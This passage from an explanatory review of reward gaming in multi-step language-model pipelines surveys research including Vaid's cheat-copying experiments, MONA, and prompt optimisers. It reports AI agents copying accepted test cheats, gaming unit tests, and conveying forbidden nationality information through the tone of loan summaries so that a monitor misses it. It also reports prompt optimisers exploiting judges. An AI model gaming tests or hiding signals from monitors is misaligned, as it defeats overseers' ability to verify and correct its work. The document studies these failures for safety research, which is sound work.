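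Vaid isolated the effect of an example by planting cheats in the file and keeping the instructions the same. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So the choice of model for a frozen step can matter as much as freezing it.

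Agents seem to copy a cheat both because the label seems to permit it and because the code shows them how to pass. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68% with the code unchanged, so the label matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. Catching a bad message also does not undo its effect on a step that has already read it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file cheated themselves.

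Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than those with planted files, because neighbours may also share other influences, such as warnings from honest agents. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

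The experiments used teams of similar agents working on the same job, rather than pipelines with different roles, and every task was a programming problem. The models' developers had also trained them with RL before release, so the experiments don't show how a step trained only by imitation would behave. But language models of every kind adapt to examples in their input, so imitation training offers no obvious protection.

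### What a separate, frozen model protects

If the checker in the iron pipeline has its own frozen weights, training the query writer can't change the checker's verdict on a given draft and set of passages. But training can still change the kind of drafts the checker receives, and the checker's weaknesses may lead it to wrongly approve them. Freezing the checker also doesn't protect an earlier step that is still learning. If step 4 trains on the final reward, it learns to send passages that the frozen checker approves, just as the "mind" gets credit for what the "face" writes.

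The checker's inputs therefore need as much attention as its weights. A developer might try to help the checker by adding a log of past answers, marked with whether the grader accepted them. In Vaid's experiments, a record of this kind was enough to make mostly honest agents cheat, without any training. A checker that receives only the current draft and its passages has no such record to copy.

Starting each question with a clean context also seems to help. Vaid had agents solve a second problem after the first, starting from an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over and received only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Passing on only the notes removed most of the effect, even though both agents had the same weights.

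If steps do need a shared record, it matters when a problem gets flagged. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was already marked as accepted in the file. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but the experiments didn't include this.

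## Can a step be trained so that later rewards do not reach it?

When a step learns from the final reward, as step 4 of the iron pipeline does when it gets credit for the checker's verdict, a developer can take that credit away. Separate weights and clean inputs do not help in this case. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and tests it on three tasks. Training is myopic because it adjusts each step only for the reward that the step earns itself. Any foresight has to come from an approval reward, which an overseer sets by judging in advance how useful a message will be to the rest of the task.

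### Two objectives

Suppose each of a pipeline's $n$ steps earns a reward $r_j$, and the last of these rewards scores the final result. The two methods adjust step $k$ to maximise different things:

$$\text{Ordinary RL:}\ \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=k}^{n}\gamma^{\,j-k}\, r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[r^I_k + r^A_k\big]$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The step's immediate reward is $r^I_k$, and the overseer's approval is $r^A_k$. In practice, a single score can serve as both.

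The change to the training code is small. The developer runs the whole pipeline as usual, cuts each recorded run into one-step episodes, and applies the ordinary policy-gradient update to each episode. Only the last step still learns from the final score, because that score is its immediate reward.

Some invented numbers show the effect on step 4. A judge gives 0.9 to a fair set of passages and 0.8 to a set that leaves out the trial that found no benefit. The final reward averages 0.5 after the fair set and 0.7 after the slanted one. With $\gamma = 1$, ordinary RL adds the two rewards and favours the slanted set, 1.5 to 1.4, while MONA uses only the judge's score and favours the fair set, 0.9 to 0.8. If the judge can't tell the sets apart and gives both 0.9, ordinary RL favours the slanted set even more strongly, but MONA favours neither. MONA's main attraction is that it can avoid encouraging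 a trick the overseer would never have noticed. But if the judge finds the slanted set more convincing and scores it higher, MONA also trains the step to slant the set.

Farquhar and colleagues call that last case single-step reward hacking, and MONA does not address it. They designed MONA for multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy needs at least two steps to earn a high score.

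### What the causal argument proves

Theorem 3.1 in the paper states the claim about incentives precisely. It uses a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it affects and marks the rewards used to train a given decision. A decision has a "control incentive" on a quantity if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that quantity, to one of those rewards. Informally, the system could score higher if it could set that quantity directly.

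Under ordinary RL, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and every state affects a reward that counts. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the action still affects everything that follows, but the only rewards that count are its own immediate reward and the approval. Later states affect neither, so the agent has an incentive to control only the present state and those two rewards.

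The proof is short and limited in scope. The system still has an incentive to influence the overseer, for instance by making a poor action look promising. The proof also describes what training rewards, not what a trained network will do. The diagram covers one decision at a time and omits the network's weights, so it doesn't rule out a habit spreading from a later step to an earlier one through shared weights. Farquhar and colleagues used one language model for both steps of their language tasks, so this could have happened in their experiments.

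They also warn that a short horizon guarantees nothing, because a step that looks best on its own merits could happen to set up a later trick. A longer horizon does not always raise the total reward either. In a small example of theirs, a system that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

### Writing tests, then code

In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to solve the problem. Another copy of the model, which stayed fixed, scored each test for validity and correctness but ignored how well the tests covered the problem. The code earned up to 1 for the share of the tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The tests' score counted a tenth as much as the code's.

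Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the model tried during training. They trained on 649 problems, with ten runs for each method, and measured real performance with carefully made tests that neither method used in training.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary RL usually wrote the same easy test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, each test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the code returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, worth 0.016 of reward. Later in training, the model moved to a more general trick, repeating one test and returning a constant. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on the separate tests. The MONA model, whose code did sort the list, did better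 on those tests despite a lower measured reward.

The two models' tests began to differ before the reward curves made the gaming obvious. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a string. Partway through training, the ordinary RL model's tests covered only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model's also covered whole sentences and single letters. Both sets of tests contained mistakes, so the MONA model was not simply more careful.

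Giving the test score more weight would probably not have prevented the gaming. An easy test repeated ten times is valid and correct, so the judge would score it as highly as a thoughtful set. The judge's score even favors easy tests somewhat, because a model is more likely to get them right. The MONA model's tests did not become trivial in these runs, but its reward gave no credit for difficulty.

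### Summarising a loan application

The second task is closer to the iron pipeline, because the later step's only input is the earlier step's output. The model first summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone.

The researchers generated the applications so that a model could earn more reward by using nationality than by using cash flow alone. They first labelled each applicant "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of the labels at random and assigned nationalities according to the resulting labels. Cash flow therefore predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A decision earned +1 if it matched the label and −1 if it didn't, so a model using only cash flow could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

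A separate model monitored the summaries, rating each from 0 to 10 on how far it mentioned or alluded to nationality. The summary lost 0.1 points for each rating point. The researchers ran each training method five times.

Ordinary RL soon scored well above 0.4, which was possible only by using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties averaged less than 0.002. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary RL model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

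The tone of the summaries differed with the applicant's nationality. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the nationality favoured in the labels, the summary described the loan as small compared with her income. When she was English, it said that her extremely low margin needed careful consideration. Other negative summaries focused on information that no application contained, such as a credit history. This is a real case of the disguised leak in the earlier two-step example, and a person reading only one summary would probably not have noticed it.

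The MONA result is weaker evidence that approval can teach an early step to do its job well. The summary step's only substantial reward was the monitor's penalty, which was almost always close to zero, so that step had very little to learn from. Most of the learning must have happened in the decision step. Freezing the summary step and training only the decisions might have worked about as well, at least if the two steps had separate weights. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the leak depended on the later reward reaching the summary.

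### Blocking a camera

Farquhar and colleagues used a simple 4×4 grid world to study longer tasks. It contains two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera records a box going in. The agent can get around this by blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

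To supply approval, the researchers computed the best policy for what the designer really wanted and used that policy's expected future reward as the overseer's foresight. With this approval and a horizon of one move, the agent pushed in a single box. It blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew.

Adding random noise to the approval made it less useful, and the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without gaming. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon to succeed, but it gamed less than with very noisy approval. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the more boxes the agent needed to block the camera, the longer the horizon could be before gaming appeared.

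An intermediate horizon lets rewards reach back a limited number of steps. In the iron pipeline, for example, the query writer could get credit for the documents that step 3 selects but not for the final answer. To choose that number safely, the developer needs a rough idea of how many steps the simplest trick would take, and usually won't have one.

### The same rewards, with and without gaming

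In the comparisons on all three tasks, the two methods received the same rewards for every step and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps. Adding a process reward to ordinary RL therefore did not prevent gaming. This combination rewarded the model for a first step that satisfied the judge and also raised the later score, and a trivial test or a slanted summary did both.

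This qualifies the case for process supervision, because the earlier studies of mathematics problems did not show that a step with its own score stops adapting to later steps. A developer has to choose both what to score and which earlier steps each score should train. Even in a pipeline with no final reward, step 4 could learn to select passages that make step 6's own score easier to earn, if that score is also used to train step 4.

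All three tasks were deliberately easy to game, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary RL produces such strategies in practice. In a further experiment, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried some forms of collusion, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 if their limit was high and 0.01 if it was low, but then settled on bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA. The researchers suspect that problems with the training setup prevented stable cooperation, so the result is weak evidence about either method.

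### When approval comes from running the next step

An overseer's opinion may seem a poor substitute for observing the outcome, so a natural compromise is to run a frozen copy of the later step on the message and use its score as the approval. The frozen copy doesn't learn, so the two steps can't develop a private code together.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. They still trained the summary step only on approval for that step, but calculated the approval by giving each summary to a frozen decision-maker and scoring the resulting decision. The gaming returned, as the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. The frozen model responded to the tone as any reader might. When the researchers changed an applicant's nationality, the decisions changed too.

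This result applies directly to systems that train one step against frozen later steps, as s3 does with its searcher. The searcher can still learn what influences its particular answering model. The risk is smaller in s3 than in the loan task because the searcher passes on documents and can't write persuasive text, as a query rewriter or a summariser could.

A second test helps to separate the two kinds of influence. The researchers took summaries from models at different stages of the main loan experiment and gave them to a frozen decision-maker. They then measured how much more reward the trained model got from its own decisions:

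$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{own}}}$$

Early in ordinary RL, the frozen model could use the slanted summaries almost as well as the trained one, so the step that wrote them was exploiting the way an untrained reader responds to tone. The trained model's advantage then rose steadily, which suggests that the two steps had begun to coordinate on signals that the frozen model read less well. Freezing the later step would probably have prevented this coordination, but not the earlier exploitation of tone.

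The MONA model's advantage was about 50%, so a frozen decision-maker got roughly half as much reward from its summaries. The summaries were neutral and the model had learned to make better decisions from them, so a large advantage is not by itself a sign of gaming. To test for gaming, a developer also has to change the forbidden information and see whether the decision changes.

### What the overseer may use

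There are several other ways to produce an approval that fall between using a person's opinion and using the real outcome. Farquhar and colleagues rank six methods, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to a search query in the iron pipeline.

| How the overseer forms the approval | Applied to a search query | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines completing the task personally | A librarian asks whether the query would help them find the evidence | Good queries that only the pipeline could exploit get no credit |
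| Predicts how useful the step will be to the system | A librarian judges whether the query would help the pipeline | A query can look better than it is |
| Asks a more powerful predictor | A prediction market forecasts the final score | Traders may foresee gaming and price it in |
| Completes the task in a simulation or in reality | A person or frozen model answers from the search results | The query can steer whoever completes the task |
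| Lets the AI system complete the task in a simulation | The trained pipeline answers in a test copy | Most tricks that ordinary RL finds work here too |
| Observes the real result | The developer passes the final score back to the query writer | The same as ordinary RL |

The main language-task experiments used the second kind of approval, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. The frozen decision-maker is an example of the fourth kind.

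The third row shows that an approval can fail by predicting a flawed reward too well. A trader in a market on the loan task might notice the coded nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention the reason. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it works. Two of the paper's mathematical results support this. If the approval equals the future reward that an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as that expert, so it can improve on imitation. If it equals the future reward of the best possible policy, meaning the one that scores highest, MONA finds a policy that scores equally well. When the score has a flaw, the highest-scoring policy exploits it, so an approval that forecasts the score perfectly would bring back all the gaming.

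The overseer therefore needs to know a lot about the task, but should approve a step only for reasons that the designer would accept. Some steps are easier to judge this way than others. A librarian can see why a query for trials in people who are not anaemic would help, but the overseer of an aeroplane design in Steven Byrnes's earlier example would struggle to see why anyone should ask about the temperature at a bolt factory.

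### How much depended on the starting model

A mistake in one experiment suggested that the monitor's penalty was not what taught the model to hide nationality in coded summaries. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so a summary earned more for mentioning nationality. The model trained by ordinary RL still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it.

Farquhar and colleagues, who added this finding when they updated the paper, think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before their training began. If the model almost never writes "the applicant is Welsh" but often varies its tone, it will learn the link between tone and reward first, even though stating the nationality would earn more reward.

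The coded summaries therefore depend partly on the starting model, and a different one might have stated nationality openly and triggered the monitor. This makes the loan task weaker evidence that monitoring teaches concealment. But it also raises concern about pipelines with no monitor, because a model that already avoids certain words may conceal what it is using even when mentioning it isn't penalized.

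MONA might have avoided gaming through the same luck, if its model rarely tried it. In the coding task, the researchers confirmed that both models tried strategies that would have gamed the tests. In the camera world, they started MONA from a neural network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned this and pushed in a single box, after about as much training as MONA needed from scratch. The approval in that test came from a policy that already did the right thing, so an ordinary overseer might correct a bad habit less reliably.

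### A learned overseer

People can't approve every step of a long training run, so a developer would probably train a model to do it. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tried this in the grid world in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first checked the difference between ordinary RL and MONA in the original team's released result files, without rerunning the full training. In those files, ordinary RL gamed the task in 91.5% of cases and did what the designer intended in 7.7%. MONA with exact approval never gamed the task and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

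Heath then replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to gaming, and the reward was the difference between the two. The best version never gamed the task either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and otherwise failed to get a box into the hole.

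This zero is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to block the camera and score twice. Heath makes this point too and attributes the poor performance mainly to short training. The best run lasted 1,536 steps of PPO, while the original runs lasted about a million. Most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or one that games the reward.

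The classifiers also needed labelled examples of gaming, and a developer who could label them could also penalise them directly. MONA's main promise is that it works when the overseer can't recognise gaming. Experiments with a learned overseer that depends on those labels test how well MONA tolerates imperfect approval, but not whether it works without the ability to detect gaming.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

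MONA still leaves room for gaming within a single step, and one step of a pipeline can do a lot. In the coding task, the second step could pass the tests by checking for each expected input and returning the matching answer. It needs no help from the first step to do this, so MONA doesn't discourage it. A query writer trained on a librarian's approval would likewise learn to produce queries that impress librarians. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such gaming is usually easier to detect and prevent than a strategy spread over several steps. They advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it could not do unacceptable harm on its own.

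However, shorter steps need more approvals and give the system less freedom. Approving every query separately could mean thousands of judgements for one literature review, but a step that composes a whole search strategy is hard to judge in advance.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand beforehand. The paper uses the same example as Byrnes, AlphaGo's 37th move, which puzzled expert players until they saw how the game developed. In Go, the reward is exactly right, so a winning move is good even if no one understands it. With a flawed reward, a high-reward move that the overseer can't understand could be brilliant or could be exploiting the flaw, and MONA discards both kinds.

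In a search pipeline, MONA could discard what outcome tuning does well, such as finding which of many sensible queries suit a particular search engine. Under strict MONA, the query writer would never learn this from the answers. A process reward for queries that find known studies could recover part of the loss. The loan and coding experiments can't be used to estimate the size of the loss, because the researchers designed both tasks so that the measured reward would diverge from the real goal.

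For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended improving monitoring first instead of using MONA, because people could still detect most gaming and correct it before it did serious harm. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare, disguised violations of some rule and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. A medical pipeline that must never misrepresent a study might be one such case.

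### Should process and outcome rewards be mixed?

Some AI safety researchers argue that developers should use process rewards or outcome rewards, but not both. A system trained only on outcomes may game them, but its training doesn't reward hiding how, so its reasoning or intermediate messages may reveal the problem. A system trained only on process rewards has no final score to game, though it may be less capable. Mixing the two can reward a system for gaming the final score while appearing not to. The earlier OpenAI finding about penalised reasoning is an example. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

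Myopic training is an exception to the argument. If no later reward reaches a step, training can't teach it to covertly raise the final score while satisfying its own judge. Under MONA, the pipeline has both process and outcome rewards, but no early step learns from both.

The accident in the loan task counts against part of this argument. The monitor rewarded openness, but the summaries still carried nationality in disguised form. Removing the monitor to avoid mixing would presumably not have made them more open. The problem arose because the decision reward reached the summary step. Outcome training alone can therefore produce hidden signals if the starting model already avoids stating the information openly.

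Several mixed systems have also done well, including Proof-of-Use, Chen and colleagues' three-step search system, and the tutors trained with a strong penalty for giving away the solution.

Good results of this kind are not conclusive, though. The model that ordinary RL produced on the loan task had nearly perfect scores and almost no violations, so it would also have looked like a success if judged only by its decisions and its monitor. Changing the nationality revealed the problem. Most mixed systems have not had a comparable test. Proof-of-Use comes closest by altering the evidence, but that tests how the agent assesses documents, not what its answer depends on.

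The kind of process reward seems to matter more than whether a system mixes process and final rewards. Chen and colleagues penalised repeated document numbers and overlong answers, which a program can check exactly, so a step can hardly commit these faults undetected. The loan monitor had to judge whether a text hinted at something, which a text can do in many ways. Mixing rewards is therefore most dangerous when the step writes free text, its judge can miss violations, and the missed violations raise the final reward. The summary step of the loan task met all three conditions.

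Developers can also limit mixing without adopting MONA in full. Reward targeting and the sentence-by-sentence credit in *Copying Is Not Grounding* both restrict which rewards can reach which text, and a developer could set these restrictions separately for each step of a pipeline.

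## Does it matter whether weights, prompts or choices are optimized?

A developer who uses the final reward to optimize a step can still choose what the reward changes. RL changes the model's weights. Alternatively, a program can rewrite the step's prompt, or the developer can leave the weights and prompt alone, sample several attempts and keep the one that scores best. All three methods favour whatever scores well, but they differ in how much they can change the step's behaviour and how easily a developer can see and undo the change.

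### Choosing among attempts

To apply best-of-n to the iron pipeline's query writer, one could draw 64 sets of queries, run the later steps on each, and keep the run whose answer scores highest. A real user's question has no reference answer to score against, so the scorer usually has to be learned, like WebGPT's reward model.

Researchers measure how far this moves the step with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

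$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_0(m)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0(m)$ is the probability that the unchanged model writes message $m$, and $\pi(m)$ is its probability after selection. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n,

$$D \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $n = 64$, this is $4.16 - 0.98$, or about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 4.6 bits. Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, a model gives one of two outputs with equal probability and the scorer prefers the second. As $n$ grows, the second output becomes almost certain, but the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats.

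The same example shows why gaming is possible even when the divergence is small. Cheating that is already common can become nearly universal with little divergence. If each of a step's $n$ attempts is independently a cheat with probability $p$, and the scorer always ranks a cheat first, the chosen attempt is a cheat with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Cheats before selection | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
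|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0004% | 0.0016% | 0.006% |

Selecting among $n$ candidates can make a cheat at most $n$ times as common, so very rare cheats stay rare. RL has no such limit, because each update starts from the model the previous update produced. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and an RL-tuned version did so in 13.9%. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one pair of models.

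The bound also depends on where the developer selects. Choosing one of 64 complete runs moves the whole chain by at most 3.2 nats, while choosing the best of 64 messages separately at each of six steps can move it by up to 19 nats. In either case, the developer can undo the change by switching selection off, unless they have trained the model on the chosen attempts.

### Too much pressure on a learned scorer

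Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a developer pushes harder against a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized answers against the small models, and watched the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, these curves fitted the gold score:

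$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$, which sets the early gain, and $\beta$, which sets how fast the gain erodes. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times what it was at the peak.

RL diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement or the same damage, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal risk across methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the results were much more similar, and RL reached a slightly higher peak. Best-of-64 outperformed RL in WebGPT, but that isn't a general rule.

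How much pressure a reward model can take depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 answers. That 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but both grow slowly. Their advice is to let $K$ grow in line with $\log M$, since going further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Their test of RL reweighted sampled answers and did not train a model, so real weight updates could behave differently.

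Which outputs a scorer overrates can matter more than the optimization method. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a toy model with five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31. If the scorer overrates rare bad outputs, best-of-8 raises true quality to 0.68, but best-of-64 lowers it to 0.35. A restricted method that stands in for prompt rewriting can't concentrate on the rare outputs and ends at 0.60. But if the scorer overrates the most common bad output, the restricted method falls to 0.04.

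### How a program rewrites prompts

DSPy is a library for building pipelines in which each step, called a module, has its own prompt. Its optimizers need only the program, some training questions and a score for the final result. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, MIPROv2. It gathers worked examples by running the program, proposes instructions for each module, and then searches for the combination of examples and instructions with the best final score. If the examples come from successful runs, they can include a poor query that happened to precede a right answer.

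GEPA, a newer optimizer from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, also learns from written records of what went wrong. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a version of the program from a pool that at first holds only the original.
2. Pick one module, in rotation, and run the program on a few training questions, recording the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning.
3. Show a language model the module's prompt, these records, the scores and any written feedback from the grader, and ask it for a better prompt.
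4. Run the new version on the same questions. If the score rises, add it to the pool and test it on a separate validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average validation score. In step 1, it samples from versions that do best on at least one validation question, rather than always picking the best version overall. This preserves ideas that help only on some questions. On four tasks, this gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the best version overall.

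The table compares GEPA with GRPO on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Before | RL on weights | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions needing several facts | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer, checking claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, protecting private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
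| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average with 1,839 to 7,051 runs per task, while RL gained 3.7 with 24,000. But RL received only a number for each run, while GEPA could also use the grader's comments, which in a multi-step search may cover each search separately. Part of GEPA's advantage may therefore come from process feedback. The RL baseline may also have been weak, since Ziems and colleagues gained 10.4 points on HoVer using RL with the same model, though with a different program and measure.

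### Readable prompts can still surprise

GEPA expanded a one-line prompt asking for a second search query into a page of advice about looking for missing facts and not rephrasing the question. A developer can check in a few minutes whether the new prompt fits the step's intended role, which nobody can do with a weight update. The prompt also includes a suggestion to search for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, probably left over from a training question.

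People can spot some gaming by reading the optimized prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes prompt optimizers used in production to review contracts and code. One optimizer replaced a code judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output and silently scored everything 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the broken prompt, and a human audit caught the problem.

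Another prompt instructed an agent to fill its explanations with terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at identifying defects. A reviewer who didn't know which terms the judge favoured could easily mistake the instruction for a house style rule.

Even a careful reader can't reliably predict what a prompt will do. Wahi's AI reviewer approved six changes that lowered measured scores, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These incidents come from small test sets, so they don't show how common the problem is. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful prompts that still described the task correctly. They found one that added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME from 76% to 10%. The model ended most responses with the words "final answer" instead of an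 actual answer. Limiting the number of edits therefore doesn't limit the change in behaviour.

Optimized prompts can also carry over to other models. Prompts that GEPA tuned on the 8-billion-parameter model raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The transferred prompts can't have depended mainly on the smaller model's quirks. But the tasks and their graders stayed the same, so a prompt that exploited a flaw in a grader could have carried over too.

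When a pipeline's steps share weights, prompt rewriting lets you change one step without changing the prompts or weights of the others. A new prompt for the query writer can affect the checker only through what the checker reads. Combining prompt rewriting with best-of-n removes some of this safety. Suppose a new prompt raises the rate of a cheat from once in 1,000 attempts to once in 20. If the scorer ranks the cheat highest, best-of-64 chooses it 6% of the time under the old prompt and 96% under the new one. The bound on best-of-n still holds, but only relative to the model with its new prompt.

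### Dividing one score among several steps

mmGRPO, by Ziems and colleagues, extends GRPO to DSPy programs. It runs the program 12 times on a question and groups matching calls, such as the second query from each run. Every call receives its run's final reward, so no module is scored by a standard of its own. The calls in a group may also have different inputs, so a query can be rewarded because an earlier search went well.

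Across three tasks and two models, the average score was 66.3 before optimization, 70.0 with MIPROv2, which optimizes prompts, 71.2 with mmGRPO, which trains the weights with RL, and 73.4 with MIPROv2 followed by mmGRPO. Prompt optimization took 1.4 hours on one processor, while RL took 18.7 hours on two. A developer can therefore get just over half of the combined gain without changing the weights.

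The trained modules sometimes performed their own tasks better. One module keeps notes on what the searches have established. Before training, it recorded as fact that a field was named after the American footballer Eli Manning, though its only source was the claim it was checking. After training, it noted that the search results didn't mention this. Ziems and colleagues picked such examples from cases where RL had helped, so the examples don't show how often this happened.

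*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, trains a reward model to score each module's outputs. It holds the module's input fixed, samples two outputs, and runs the later steps several times on each. The reward model learns to prefer the output with the higher average final reward. The developer then tunes the module against its reward model, which takes fewer runs of the whole pipeline. After each change, the reward models are updated with new comparisons.

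This makes credit assignment more precise, because the two outputs start from the same input. But the step still isn't judged by its own standard. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, maximizing the local score and maximizing the final reward give the same solution. The local score therefore has the same flaws as the final reward, like the advantages in Jia and colleagues' theorem. In one system, the local score came to favour short outputs because the final measure was F1, which penalises extra words.

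The local score also adds its own errors. It picked the output with the higher final reward in 78% of pairs, so heavy optimization could exploit its mistakes in the other 22%, as with any reward model. To limit this, Optimas keeps a change only if it improves the final reward on a validation set. This check catches errors in the local score but not in the final reward. Optimas also trains the local score to agree with the final reward, whereas an approval that excludes outcomes can disagree with it.

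### What a penalty for drifting prevents

Developers often start from a step that imitates people, then optimize it with a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from that starting point. This discourages bizarre behaviour. If optimization makes the step always produce a behaviour that had starting probability $p$, and changes nothing else, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$ nats. For a string of nonsense that the imitating model would write once in a trillion attempts, that is about 28 nats.

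But if step 4 already leaves out the trial that found no benefit one time in ten, leaving it out every time incurs a penalty of only 2.3 nats. Harmlessly rewording every message could easily incur a larger one. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while incurring only a small penalty. Developers usually average the penalty over all questions, so a step can change a great deal on a few of them without raising the average much.

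A very small divergence does guarantee something. If the scorer's error always lies within a range of width $M$, Wahi shows that optimization can change its average error by at most

$$M\sqrt{D/2}$$

This limit is a tenth of the range at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats it equals the whole range, so it rules nothing out, and the bound for best-of-64 is already above 2 nats.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The model drifted less, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

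The penalty also preserves the starting model's behavior, good or bad. If the query writer first learned from librarians, the penalty keeps it close to how they write queries. Ziems and colleagues started from general-purpose models without first training them on demonstrations, so their penalty kept the query writer close to how those models already wrote them.

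## Which steps are safest to optimize?

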